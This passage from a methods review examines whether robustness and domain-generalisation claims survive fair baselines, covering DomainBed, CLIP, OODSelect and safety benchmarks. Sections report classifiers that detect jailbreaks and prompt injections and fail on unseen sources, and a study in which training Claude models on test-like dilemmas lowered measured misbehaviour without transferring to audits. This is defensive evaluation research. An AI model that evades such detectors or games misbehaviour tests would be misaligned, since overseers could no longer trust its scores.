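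Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran a modified DomainBed on hospital data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. On chest X-rays from four sites, none of the seven specialised algorithms consistently gave a significant gain over ERM. The researchers also tested intensive-care records with artificial false clues added. One such clue was an extra feature that agreed with the correct label about 90% of the time in training but only 10% in the test domain. Some algorithms did slightly better than ERM in these tests, but only when the false clue was strong. This fits the objection from Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks lack the shifts these methods target.

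### Stopping adversarial training early

In adversarial training, the baseline turned out to depend on when training stopped. The method looks for network weights θ that solve

min_θ Σᵢ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ its label, ℓ the loss (a measure of error) and Δ the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner maximum finds the most damaging change δ to each picture, usually with projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that increase the loss. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network classifies even these altered pictures correctly.

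Practitioners commonly continue ordinary training for as long as possible, because accuracy on new pictures usually keeps improving. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that continuing adversarial training can increase robust error, the share of test pictures that a network misclassifies under attack. On CIFAR-10, with an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 levels, robust error fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although error on the attacked training pictures continued to fall. On ImageNet, robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

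Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent algorithmic gains in robustness. TRADES, then a leading method, adds a term that balances accuracy on clean and attacked pictures. The TRADES paper reported a robust error of 43.4%, 8 points below the ordinary method's final 51.4%. But the TRADES figure came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. With the network and attack used in the TRADES paper, the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3%, slightly better than TRADES. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from comparing an early checkpoint of one method with the final checkpoint of the other.

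Both sides of this comparison used test images to pick the checkpoint, which leaks information about the test set. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used those to pick the checkpoint instead. On a smaller network, the checkpoint chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so the leak made little difference here.

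Covering part of each picture, blending pairs of pictures and penalising large weights are standard remedies for overfitting, but none improved significantly on early stopping. Only extra data clearly helped. With 500,000 additional pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%. Larger networks also had lower robust error, so a new algorithm tested on a larger network needs a baseline of the same size.

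Later work has made early stopping less important by adding generated images to the training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 million generated images. Without them, the best checkpoint came at around epoch 86 of 400, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. With them, the best checkpoint came at the end of training, and short runs left the network undertrained. The early-stopped network of 2020 would now be too weak a baseline for a method that uses generated images. A fair baseline is ordinary adversarial training on the same images, run for long enough.

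### What newer methods add to web-scale pre-training

Domain generalisation has changed in a similar way. Many newer methods start from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions on hundreds of millions of examples from the web. Its training data may already include the clip art and paintings that are supposed to be new to it. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) therefore asked whether the methods had improved or only the models they start from.

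Before any further training, Teterwak and colleagues measured how well CLIP had learned each test picture. CLIP converts a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the lists measures how closely CLIP associates the picture with the phrase. The researchers calculated this similarity for each picture and its correct label. They discarded the extremes, where many labels were wrong or the label appeared as text in the picture, then classed the remaining pictures above 0.21 as well learned and those below as poorly learned. Every method started from the same CLIP network and trained on the same data from five DomainBed datasets.

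| Method | All pictures | Well learned | Poorly learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| MIRO with parameter averaging | 77.7% | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CORAL, the best algorithm in DomainBed, did slightly worse than ERM here. CLIPood and MIRO did much better than either. Both keep the network close to the original CLIP while it learns the new task. CLIPood constrains the network's weights and outputs, and MIRO constrains its internal features.

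On well-learned pictures, CLIPood led ERM by 13.6 points but the unchanged CLIP by only 5.7. ERM had made CLIP less accurate on these pictures, and avoiding that loss accounts for more than half of CLIPood's lead over ERM. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit what CLIP learned in pre-training. But on poorly learned pictures, CLIPood led ERM by about 10 points and the unchanged CLIP by 9, so pre-training cannot account for the whole gain.

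Progress among the newer methods is less clear. On poorly learned pictures, CLIPood (2023) did no better than MIRO with parameter averaging, a combination of two methods from 2022. Both scored more than 18 points below models whose training included the test domain. About two thirds of that gap came from the wildlife camera pictures, where CLIPood identified 19.9% of the poorly learned animals.

This comparison held the network and data fixed, but not the tuning. Each method used its inventors' recommended settings, so part of the 10-point lead over ERM may come from better settings. ERM might have damaged CLIP less with settings chosen by a DomainBed-style search.

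### Methods that combine video, sound and sensor data

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) did equalise tuning in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, tests methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets and trained 7,402 networks. Within each dataset, all methods used the same networks, data splits and training budget. The researchers tried each method with its default settings and ten random ones, then selected among these by training-domain validation.

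| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of recorded speakers | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 1.0 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 2.0 |
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 5.1 |
| Motor faults at unfamiliar speeds | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 8.3 |

The leads in the first two rows are too small to mean much. In the second row, the standard deviation of accuracy across training runs was 1.6 points for ERM and 1.3 for MOOSA. Picking the highest of eight test scores after the fact also favours the specialised methods. The lead on motor faults is harder to dismiss, because MOOSA, which also trains the network to predict one kind of input from another, beat ERM by 6.8 to 9.1 points at all four test speeds. Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits the first two tasks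 but not this one.

MBCD's lead on kitchen actions depended on the network. Dong and colleagues found that it beat ERM by 5.1 points with the convolutional networks used in the main experiments, but by only 0.7 with transformers, where two other specialised methods fell below ERM. MBCD also came last on motor faults. A controlled comparison is therefore valid only for the network and task it used, and researchers have to repeat it on others before recommending a method more widely.

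Dong and colleagues acknowledge that ten random trials may not find the best settings, but argue that this cannot explain the small gains because it handicaps ERM and its competitors alike. This argument is only partly convincing, because a specialised method usually has more settings than ERM, so ten trials cover less of its range. Including the default settings reduces this problem.

They also tested CLIP without any training on the benchmark. A large version scored 91.1% on actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters, 20 points above the best specialised method, but only 33.0% on kitchen actions, far below ERM. We can't tell from this comparison which method is better, because the network changes as well as the method. But the results do show that a stronger pre-trained model can matter far more than the choice of method on one shift and fail to help on another.

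### Detecting malicious prompts from unseen sources

The same question arises for safety classifiers that screen a language model's prompts. Some look for jailbreaks, which try to get around the model's safety training, or for prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails that an AI agent reads. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, about 47% of them malicious.

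Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from training and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912. By this measure, the usual test overstated performance on new sources by 8.4 points. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B and about 16 for two smaller Qwen models.

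Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, which made a shortcut possible. A classifier could recognise the style of a collection of business emails, for example, and label everything in it benign. The activations contained enough information for this, since a separate classifier could use them to identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy. Single-class datasets were only part of the explanation, because accuracy also dropped by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that mixed both classes when each was left out of training.

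Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. One was DANN, a DomainBed algorithm that trains a classifier's features so that a second network cannot tell which dataset they came from. It raised average accuracy on unseen datasets by only 0.4 points, and its results were unstable. The largest gain, 0.7 points, came on Gemma, from removing features that had seemed to depend on particular datasets. Reweighting the training examples did not help.

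These changes are in accuracy and the 8.4-point gap is in AUC, so they are not directly comparable. But the accuracy gaps were also far larger than any improvement. For four of the six datasets that had their own test sets, accuracy was 17 to 25 points lower when the dataset was absent from training. Fomin tuned the remedies only moderately, so better versions might improve accuracy more.

Fomin tried to fix the problem by removing the 16 activation directions that best identified a prompt's dataset, but average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34 on a dataset of attacks through an agent's tools. This suggests the problem is difficult because the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so removing one damages the other.

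### Training on cases that resemble the test

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem with language models' own behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested older Claude models for misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. Other training carried over to quite different situations. For example, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the fictional test to about zero. Both kinds of training improved the test score, so it was impossible to tell from that score alone which had the wider effect.

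Controlling for capability would not have solved this. A model can learn the right answers to one kind of dilemma without becoming more capable, and its gain would pass a capability-matched comparison. In Fomin's experiments, performance fell on new datasets even though the language model and the type of classifier stayed the same. A matched baseline is still necessary, but showing that a gain generalises also requires testing on cases from a source not used in training or tuning.

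## Re-analyses with a different baseline or a different test set

Researchers can also check a robustness claim without retraining the models, by changing either the baseline or the test pictures. The best-known change of baseline concerns CLIP, which seemed at first to be an exception to the accuracy trend. OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ordinary ImageNet classifiers lost about 12. CLIP was tested zero-shot, meaning that it had not been trained on ImageNet's labels and instead picked the category whose name best matched each picture.

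### Looking for the source of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so its place above the trend did not show which difference mattered. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five explanations: the number of training pictures, the kind of pictures, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains a model to match each picture with its own caption. They could rule out the number of pictures immediately, because the experiments on subsets of ImageNet had shown that more data of the same kind only moves a model along the trend.

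To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training pictures. They then trained the same type of image network on them twice, once with ordinary class labels and once with captions and CLIP's method. Both networks followed roughly the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's models. Starting the caption training from the language half of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

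The prompts and the contrastive loss did not explain the robustness gains either. Fang and colleagues ran more than a hundred experiments with different prompt wordings, and the wordings that raised effective robustness did so only by lowering accuracy, much as random guessing would. Models trained with contrastive methods on ImageNet images alone had little or no effective robustness.

The remaining possible explanation was the kind of pictures used in training. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million Flickr photographs with captions, and CLIP models trained on it do better on the shifted tests than the ImageNet trend predicts. To remove nearly all the language from this training, Fang and colleagues trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged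 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse training pictures.

This is good evidence against captions as the cause, because the pictures stayed the same while the supervision changed. But every effective robustness value in the study depended on ImageNet accuracy as the measure of in-distribution performance, and the models that did best were not trained on ImageNet.

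### A second test set reverses the verdict

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different in-distribution test set, which they made from YFCC by labelling pictures with the category names in their captions and holding out a balanced sample. They plotted the ImageNetV2 accuracy of 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 trained on YFCC, first against ImageNet accuracy and then against YFCC accuracy.

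When ImageNetV2 scores were plotted against ImageNet accuracy, the line for the YFCC models lay above the line for the ImageNet models over most of the range, as Fang and colleagues had found. The line for the ImageNet models was mostly higher when the same scores were plotted against YFCC accuracy.

The reversal occurs because a model tends to score lower on a test that doesn't match its training data. The trend predicts accuracy under shift from that score, so the prediction is also low, and the model exceeds it. Each group therefore looked robust when the test came from the other group's training source.

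### From a line to a plane

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to control for both accuracies at once. They prepare one test set for each training source and keep only the categories that all the tests share. They also train many models, some on random fractions of one source and some on mixtures of the two, so that the two accuracies do not always rise together. Where the older method fits a line, theirs fits a plane:

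β(x, y) = expit(w_x·logit(x) + w_y·logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two in-distribution tests. Least-squares regression gives the weights w_x and w_y and the constant b. The definition of effective robustness is otherwise unchanged.

They ran this comparison for ImageNet against YFCC and against LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. The figures below are averages over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and a set of sketches.

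| Comparison | Training data | ρ with ImageNet accuracy only | ρ with both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| | Both | +3.32 | +0.16 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |
| | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| | Both | +0.73 | −0.03 |

The ImageNet models start below zero because Shi and colleagues fitted each baseline to all the models in the comparison, whereas Taori and colleagues had fitted theirs to standard models only. With a baseline fitted to every group, the values must average close to zero overall, so the useful figure is the gap between groups. That gap fell from 11.0 points to almost nothing between LAION and ImageNet models, and from 4.2 points to 0.7 between YFCC and ImageNet models.

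The fit improved most where the single line had fit worst. For the models in the LAION comparison, R² on ImageNet-R rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the average prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. Adding a second predictor can never lower R² on the models used for fitting, so some increase was certain, but not one this large. Shi and colleagues also tested the plane on models not used in the fit. Publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 22.6 points above the single line and 1.3 above the plane, though on ImageNet-R they were still 7.5 points above the plane.

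### What the second control can absorb

A close fit to the plane does not prove that diverse training data brings no robustness. An invented case shows why. Let u be the logit of a model's ImageNet accuracy, v the logit of its accuracy on a LAION test, and d the share of its training pictures that came from LAION. Suppose that LAION pictures really do help under shift, adding c·d at any given ImageNet accuracy, and that they also help on the LAION test, adding k·d:

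logit(acc₂) = u + b + c·d

v = u + a + k·d

Solving the lower equation for d and substituting it into the upper one gives

logit(acc₂) = (1 − c/k)·u + (c/k)·v + (b − ac/k)

This is exactly a plane in u and v. Every model lies on it, so every model has zero effective robustness, however large the benefit c is. Accuracy on the LAION test is a proxy for the training data, and the regression attributes the data's entire contribution to that accuracy.

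Fang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues therefore disagree mainly about whether a benefit from broader training data should be called robustness. At equal ImageNet accuracy, a model trained on diverse web pictures usually does better on the shifted tests, which matters to someone choosing training data. At equal accuracy on both kinds of familiar picture, the advantage mostly disappears, so CLIP's training method does not appear to make a model lose less accuracy on the shifted tests than its accuracies on familiar pictures predict. Both papers' results count against crediting the training method for the advantage.

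*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that CLIP's strong results on renditions such as sketches come largely from similar pictures in its training set. CLIP's scores on those tests therefore partly reflect familiarity, which a control for accuracy on web pictures rightly removes. But broader data may also help with styles that a model has not seen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) varied the range of styles in the training data, sometimes leaving out the tested style, and found that robustness to clip art and sketches improved as the range grew. This held for several kinds of image network, though the gains were smaller with two larger collections of captioned web pictures.

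The plane also has practical limits. It requires known training data, so researchers can't apply it directly to OpenAI's original CLIP, whose 400 million training pictures are private. It assumes that the in-distribution tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted tests, which is doubtful if one training source is full of drawings. With more than two training sources, researchers would have to train many more models to fit a good baseline.

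Some models also kept a gain. WiSE-FT fine-tunes a pre-trained model, then combines the new weights with the original ones. Starting from LAION models, it averaged 4.7 points above the plane, with 10.2 on sketches and 7.4 on ImageNet-R but less than 1 on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. SLIP, which adds a picture-only training task to CLIP's, averaged 3.2 points above the plane after training on YFCC, down from 10.6 above the line. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from either result, because it is unclear what counts as the training data of a model with combined weights, or of one that also learned from altered copies of its pictures. Still, these gains are the study's best candidates for robustness that neither accuracy explains.

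### Benchmarks without a harmful shortcut

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al.) argues that the benchmarks on which ERM matched its specialised competitors do not pose the problem those competitors were designed to solve. If so, even a fair baseline is of little use on these benchmarks.

Their condition for a fair test of methods that avoid spurious correlations compares two classifiers. Let f_all be the most accurate classifier on the training distribution, free to use every clue, and f_core the best classifier that uses only clues whose relation to the label stays the same. A test is well specified for this purpose if

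acc₂(f_core) > acc₂(f_all)

and misspecified otherwise.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with the example of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. To add numbers to that example, let y = 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The animal's shape gives a clue equal to y plus noise, and the background gives a clue equal to m·y plus noise. The two noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. In the training data m = 1, so the best classifier adds the two clues and is right Φ(√2) = 92.1% of the time, while a classifier that uses only shape is right Φ(1) = 84.1% of the time. Under a shift that changes m, the classifier that adds the clues has an accuracy of Φ((1 + m)/√2).

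| Background clue under shift | Shape and background | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (m = 1) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Half as strong (m = 0.5) | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Useless (m = 0) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Reversed (m = −1) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The condition holds only when m is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. A shortcut can lose half its strength and still be worth using. In the row with m = 0.5, a method that completely ignored the background would score 1.5 points below ERM and would look like a failure in a benchmark table.

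The reversed case resembles the coloured digits in DomainBed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used three versions of that dataset. Colour correlates with the label in the same direction in two of them and in the opposite direction in the third. Existing methods scored well on the first two and badly on the third. Adding another training source with the usual correlation did not help, but adding one with the reversed correlation brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because colour was no longer a reliable guide to the label in the training data.

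Salaudeen and colleagues show that the strong positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, so its presence is a sign of an unsuitable test. They examined datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of shifts taken from practical applications, and found the relation in most of them, which they interpret as evidence that those datasets are misspecified. In a later version of the abstract, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations without anyone editing the data.

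The cow and camel example supports the argument but also shows a gap in the audit. Suppose m = 0 under the shift, so that the background is useless. Suppose also that each classifier uses its clues in the best way for the training data, but that some perceive shape more clearly than others. Doubling the strength of the shape clue raises accuracy on familiar pictures from 92.1% to 98.7% and accuracy under shift from 76.0% to 96.3%. These classifiers form a rising trend, yet ignoring the background would have raised their accuracy under shift to 84.1% and 97.7%. A rising trend rules out a harmful shortcut only if the models in the sample also differ in how much they rely on it. A theorem about all possible classifiers cannot guarantee that for the few hundred or few thousand that researchers train.

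The objection also doesn't apply to every use of the results. Someone who expects mild shifts, like those in the benchmarks, can still rely on the ERM results, but someone screening chest X-rays may not be able to. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI about a dataset in which many images of collapsed lungs also showed the chest tube inserted to treat them. A model that looks for the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. The argument doesn't show that specialised methods would beat ERM on better tests, either. In the hospital experiments described earlier, some did better than ERM once the false clue was strong, but only slightly.

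Work on language has raised related doubts. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared question-answering models' results on out-of-distribution datasets with specific failures that earlier research documented in such models. They challenged the assumption that these datasets reveal the failures a model would have in use.

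### Groups of pictures on which better models do worse

Accuracy on a test set can show a rising trend even when the set contains harmful shortcuts, if they affect only a minority of the pictures. In an invented example, a shortcut misleads on 30% of the pictures. Model A gets 75% of the ordinary pictures and 60% of the misleading ones right, or 70.5% overall. Model B gets 90% and 45% right, or 76.5% overall. B looks better under shift even though it is 15 points worse on the misleading pictures.

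In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues searched existing test sets for such groups with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. The method gives example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, calculates each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

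corr(acc₁, acc₂ˢ) + λ(S − Σ s_j)²

The left-hand term is the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples, with both on the probit scale. The other term keeps the selection close to a chosen size S. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the examples and 20% to tune the procedure, then reported correlations for the remaining 20%.

They recommend the largest subset whose correlation is −0.3 or lower. The table gives results for five of their seven test sets. It also includes rank correlations, because a few extreme models can distort an ordinary correlation.

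| Test data | Correlation, all examples | Size of subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
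| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

The subset contained 800 of the 2,656 pictures in VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, but only 250 of the 3,929 sketches in PACS. Hidden reversals are therefore much larger in some test sets than in others, and there are hardly any in PACS.

Salaudeen and colleagues report that the rank correlations don't change their conclusions, but the results for hospital 5 don't support that. In the 60,000-slide subset, models with higher in-distribution accuracy still tended to rank higher, so the reversal there seems to depend on extreme models. The two measures agree on the X-rays and comments.

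OODSelect searches for a negative correlation, so the one it reports could be a product of the search. Tests on held-out models partly address this worry. If the selection had only exploited chance errors of the models used for fitting, the correlation would have returned to positive in the held-out models. On the X-rays it stayed negative even when the held-out models came from different families of network, although its strength changed. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples mostly gave correlations near zero, which suggests that OODSelect was not just collecting hard cases.

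But the researchers held out no X-rays to test whether they could predict which of them would behave in the same way, so the evidence is about these particular images and not yet about a recognisable kind of patient. Wrong labels in the test data could also produce a negative correlation with no shortcut involved, because a better model more often gives the true answer to a mislabelled picture and loses a point for it. The comparison with the most misclassified examples only partly addresses this, because weaker models would get many mislabelled pictures "right". And a correlation measures how consistently better models do worse, not by how much, so a value of −0.9 could describe a loss of 20 points or of half a point.

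The evidence that the selected groups are meaningful is strongest for the X-rays, which come with medical records. In the selected subset, 68% of images had the label for other pleural conditions, compared with 61% of all the images, and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. The share of images with no abnormal finding was nearly the same (39% and 38%), so the method had not just picked one of the two classes. The selection is therefore unlikely to be arbitrary, but a 7-point difference is modest and doesn't identify a shortcut. For photographs in other datasets, the researchers used language and vision models to describe what set the selected images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

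Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against calling these models robust on that basis, because they were not trained specifically on the in-distribution data, or may have already seen all of the data.

Some accounts of the work make stronger claims than others. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* says some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The preprint says the positive trend is often an artefact of pooling different examples, but the published abstract says only that it can be, which fits the evidence better.

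### Two ways to reverse the trend

OODSelect finds reversals inside a test set whose overall trend is positive. Sanyal and colleagues made the overall trend itself negative by combining misleading features with wrong training labels. They trained more than 400 models of varied sizes and settings on satellite images in which the region was an artificial clue to the correct label. When they also made half the training labels noisy and trained until the models fitted every label, models with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy under shift. With clean labels, the relation was positive. It was also positive, though weaker, when early stopping, smaller size or stronger regularisation kept models from fitting every noisy label.

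Memorisation explains the pattern. A classifier cannot fit a wrong label with the features that determine the right one, so it gives weight to irrelevant details of that example. Each such weight does little damage on familiar data. A shift can move many irrelevant features together, however, and their effects add up. For a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the chance of misclassifying a shifted example is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

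Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here n is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are lower and upper limits on the size of their weights. The quantity γ measures how directly the average shift opposes those weights, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the largest score the classifier gives to an example on the positive side. Suppose τ = M = γ = σ = 1 and C = 5. With 10 irrelevant features, Γ is 1.25 and the chance of an error is at least 71%. With 20, Γ is 5.6 and the chance is above 99%.

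The formula also suggests why more data may not help. If the rate of wrong labels stays the same, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels, so the classifier uses more irrelevant features. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy with or without label noise, but lowered accuracy under shift when the labels were noisy. The satellite experiment had noise in half its labels, far more than a carefully checked dataset would contain, so it shows a possible result rather than a typical one.

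Inverse relations also occur without added noise. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied the tissue slides on which Miller and colleagues had found no usable linear trend. They retrained the last layer of ten networks that differed only in their random starting point, using ten random seeds for each network and training for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, accuracy on slides from a new hospital tended to fall as in-distribution accuracy rose. The range of in-distribution accuracy was narrow, so they also used a training method that pushes copies of a classifier to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range, and in some networks accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell as in-distribution accuracy increased.

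The cow and camel example shows the same pattern. With m = 0.5, a classifier starts from the animal's shape alone and gradually gives the background more weight. Its accuracy under shift rises from 84.1% to 86.8%, then falls to 85.6% at the weight that maximizes in-distribution accuracy. In-distribution accuracy rises throughout.

Teney and colleagues then showed how such a pattern can be missed. They kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks in one plot. The plot no longer showed a decline, only a vertical streak of models with similar in-distribution accuracy and very different accuracy under shift. A large study by Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same kind of streak and found no trade-off on any dataset. Differences between networks had hidden the relation within each network, as in the earlier examples of Simpson's paradox.

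Teney and colleagues used standard training on five further datasets. On four of them, in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift were inversely related, to varying degrees. These four included bird pictures with misleading backgrounds and scientific papers from different years. The epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy often did not have the best accuracy under shift, so choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy meant losing some accuracy under shift.

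This matters for the comparisons in DomainBed. Training-domain validation discards models that trade some accuracy on familiar data for robustness, so the comparison will miss any that a specialised method produces. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz may be right to insist on a selection rule that can be used in practice, but this leaves open whether specialised methods can improve robustness.

Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse relations are. They also note that the best published methods for the tissue slides beat all of their models on both measures. The trade-off they found is specific to a type of network and a way of training it, and better information about the task can remove it.

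### What remains of the original finding

None of these studies found that a robustness method from the 2020 testbed had beaten the accuracy trend. If anything, the trend on ImageNetV2 has become firmer. In Shi and colleagues' comparison with LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone gave an R² of 0.992 on ImageNetV2, and both accuracies together gave 0.999. Taori and colleagues' result still holds for what they measured, which is the overall accuracy of classifiers with the same training data on new photographs of the same general kind.

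The wider conclusions that people drew from the trend are weaker. A strong trend on pooled pictures does not show that shortcuts are rare, because shortcuts may cause errors on only a minority of the pictures, and the models in the sample may all rely on them to a similar degree. The trend is also a poor reason to choose models by in-distribution accuracy alone when the next shift may be more severe than the last. Some methods stayed on the trend, which is evidence against them as general remedies for natural shift but does not test whether they can remove a shortcut when doing so would not have raised the score.

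## Correlations between safety benchmarks and general capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues checked dozens of safety benchmarks for language models, on subjects as different as honesty, ethics, bias and resistance to misuse. They found that scores on around half were closely tied to general capability, so a developer could probably raise those scores just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety.

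Their main results come from 26 open-weight chat models released in 2023 and the first half of 2024, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Current models are far more capable, and even GPT-4o, a closed model of the time, placed clearly above all 26 in a separate ranking. The correlations below therefore describe an early generation of chat models, though audits from 2026 have tested newer ones.

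### From test scores to a correlation

A model's capability score is, as before, its position on the first principal component of the capability benchmarks. For model i, this is the weighted total

scoreᵢ = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·vⱼ

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's standardised score on benchmark j and vⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. The squares of the weights add up to 1. A simple average would give every benchmark the same weight, whereas this method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well. One of the researchers said in an online discussion of the study that averaging would probably have led to much the same conclusions.

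Capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. Zero is the sample average, so a score only shows how a model compares with the others. Among base models, the capability score had a rank correlation of 0.965 with training compute, so capability in this study is almost interchangeable with scale.

For the safety benchmarks, the researchers reversed any measure on which a low number was good, so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The share of attacks that succeeded, for example, became the share that failed. They then calculated each benchmark's capabilities correlation. Without ties, this rank correlation equals

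r = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so r = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 thus allows some neighbours to swap places while the overall order stays much the same. The preprint prints these values as percentages, so 0.8 appears there as 80%.

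For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite the correlation of 0.815 between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Pairs of their own capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.74 among chat models. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with general capability ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.40 low.

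The sample is small for distinctions finer than that. By the usual 5% standard, a rank correlation among 26 independent models has to be above about 0.39 or below about −0.39 to count as different from zero. These models are not fully independent, since half belong to the Qwen or Llama series. Chance alone could therefore have produced a "low" correlation in this study.

### Results for the models of 2024

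The table shows a selection of results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.70 | 0.82 |
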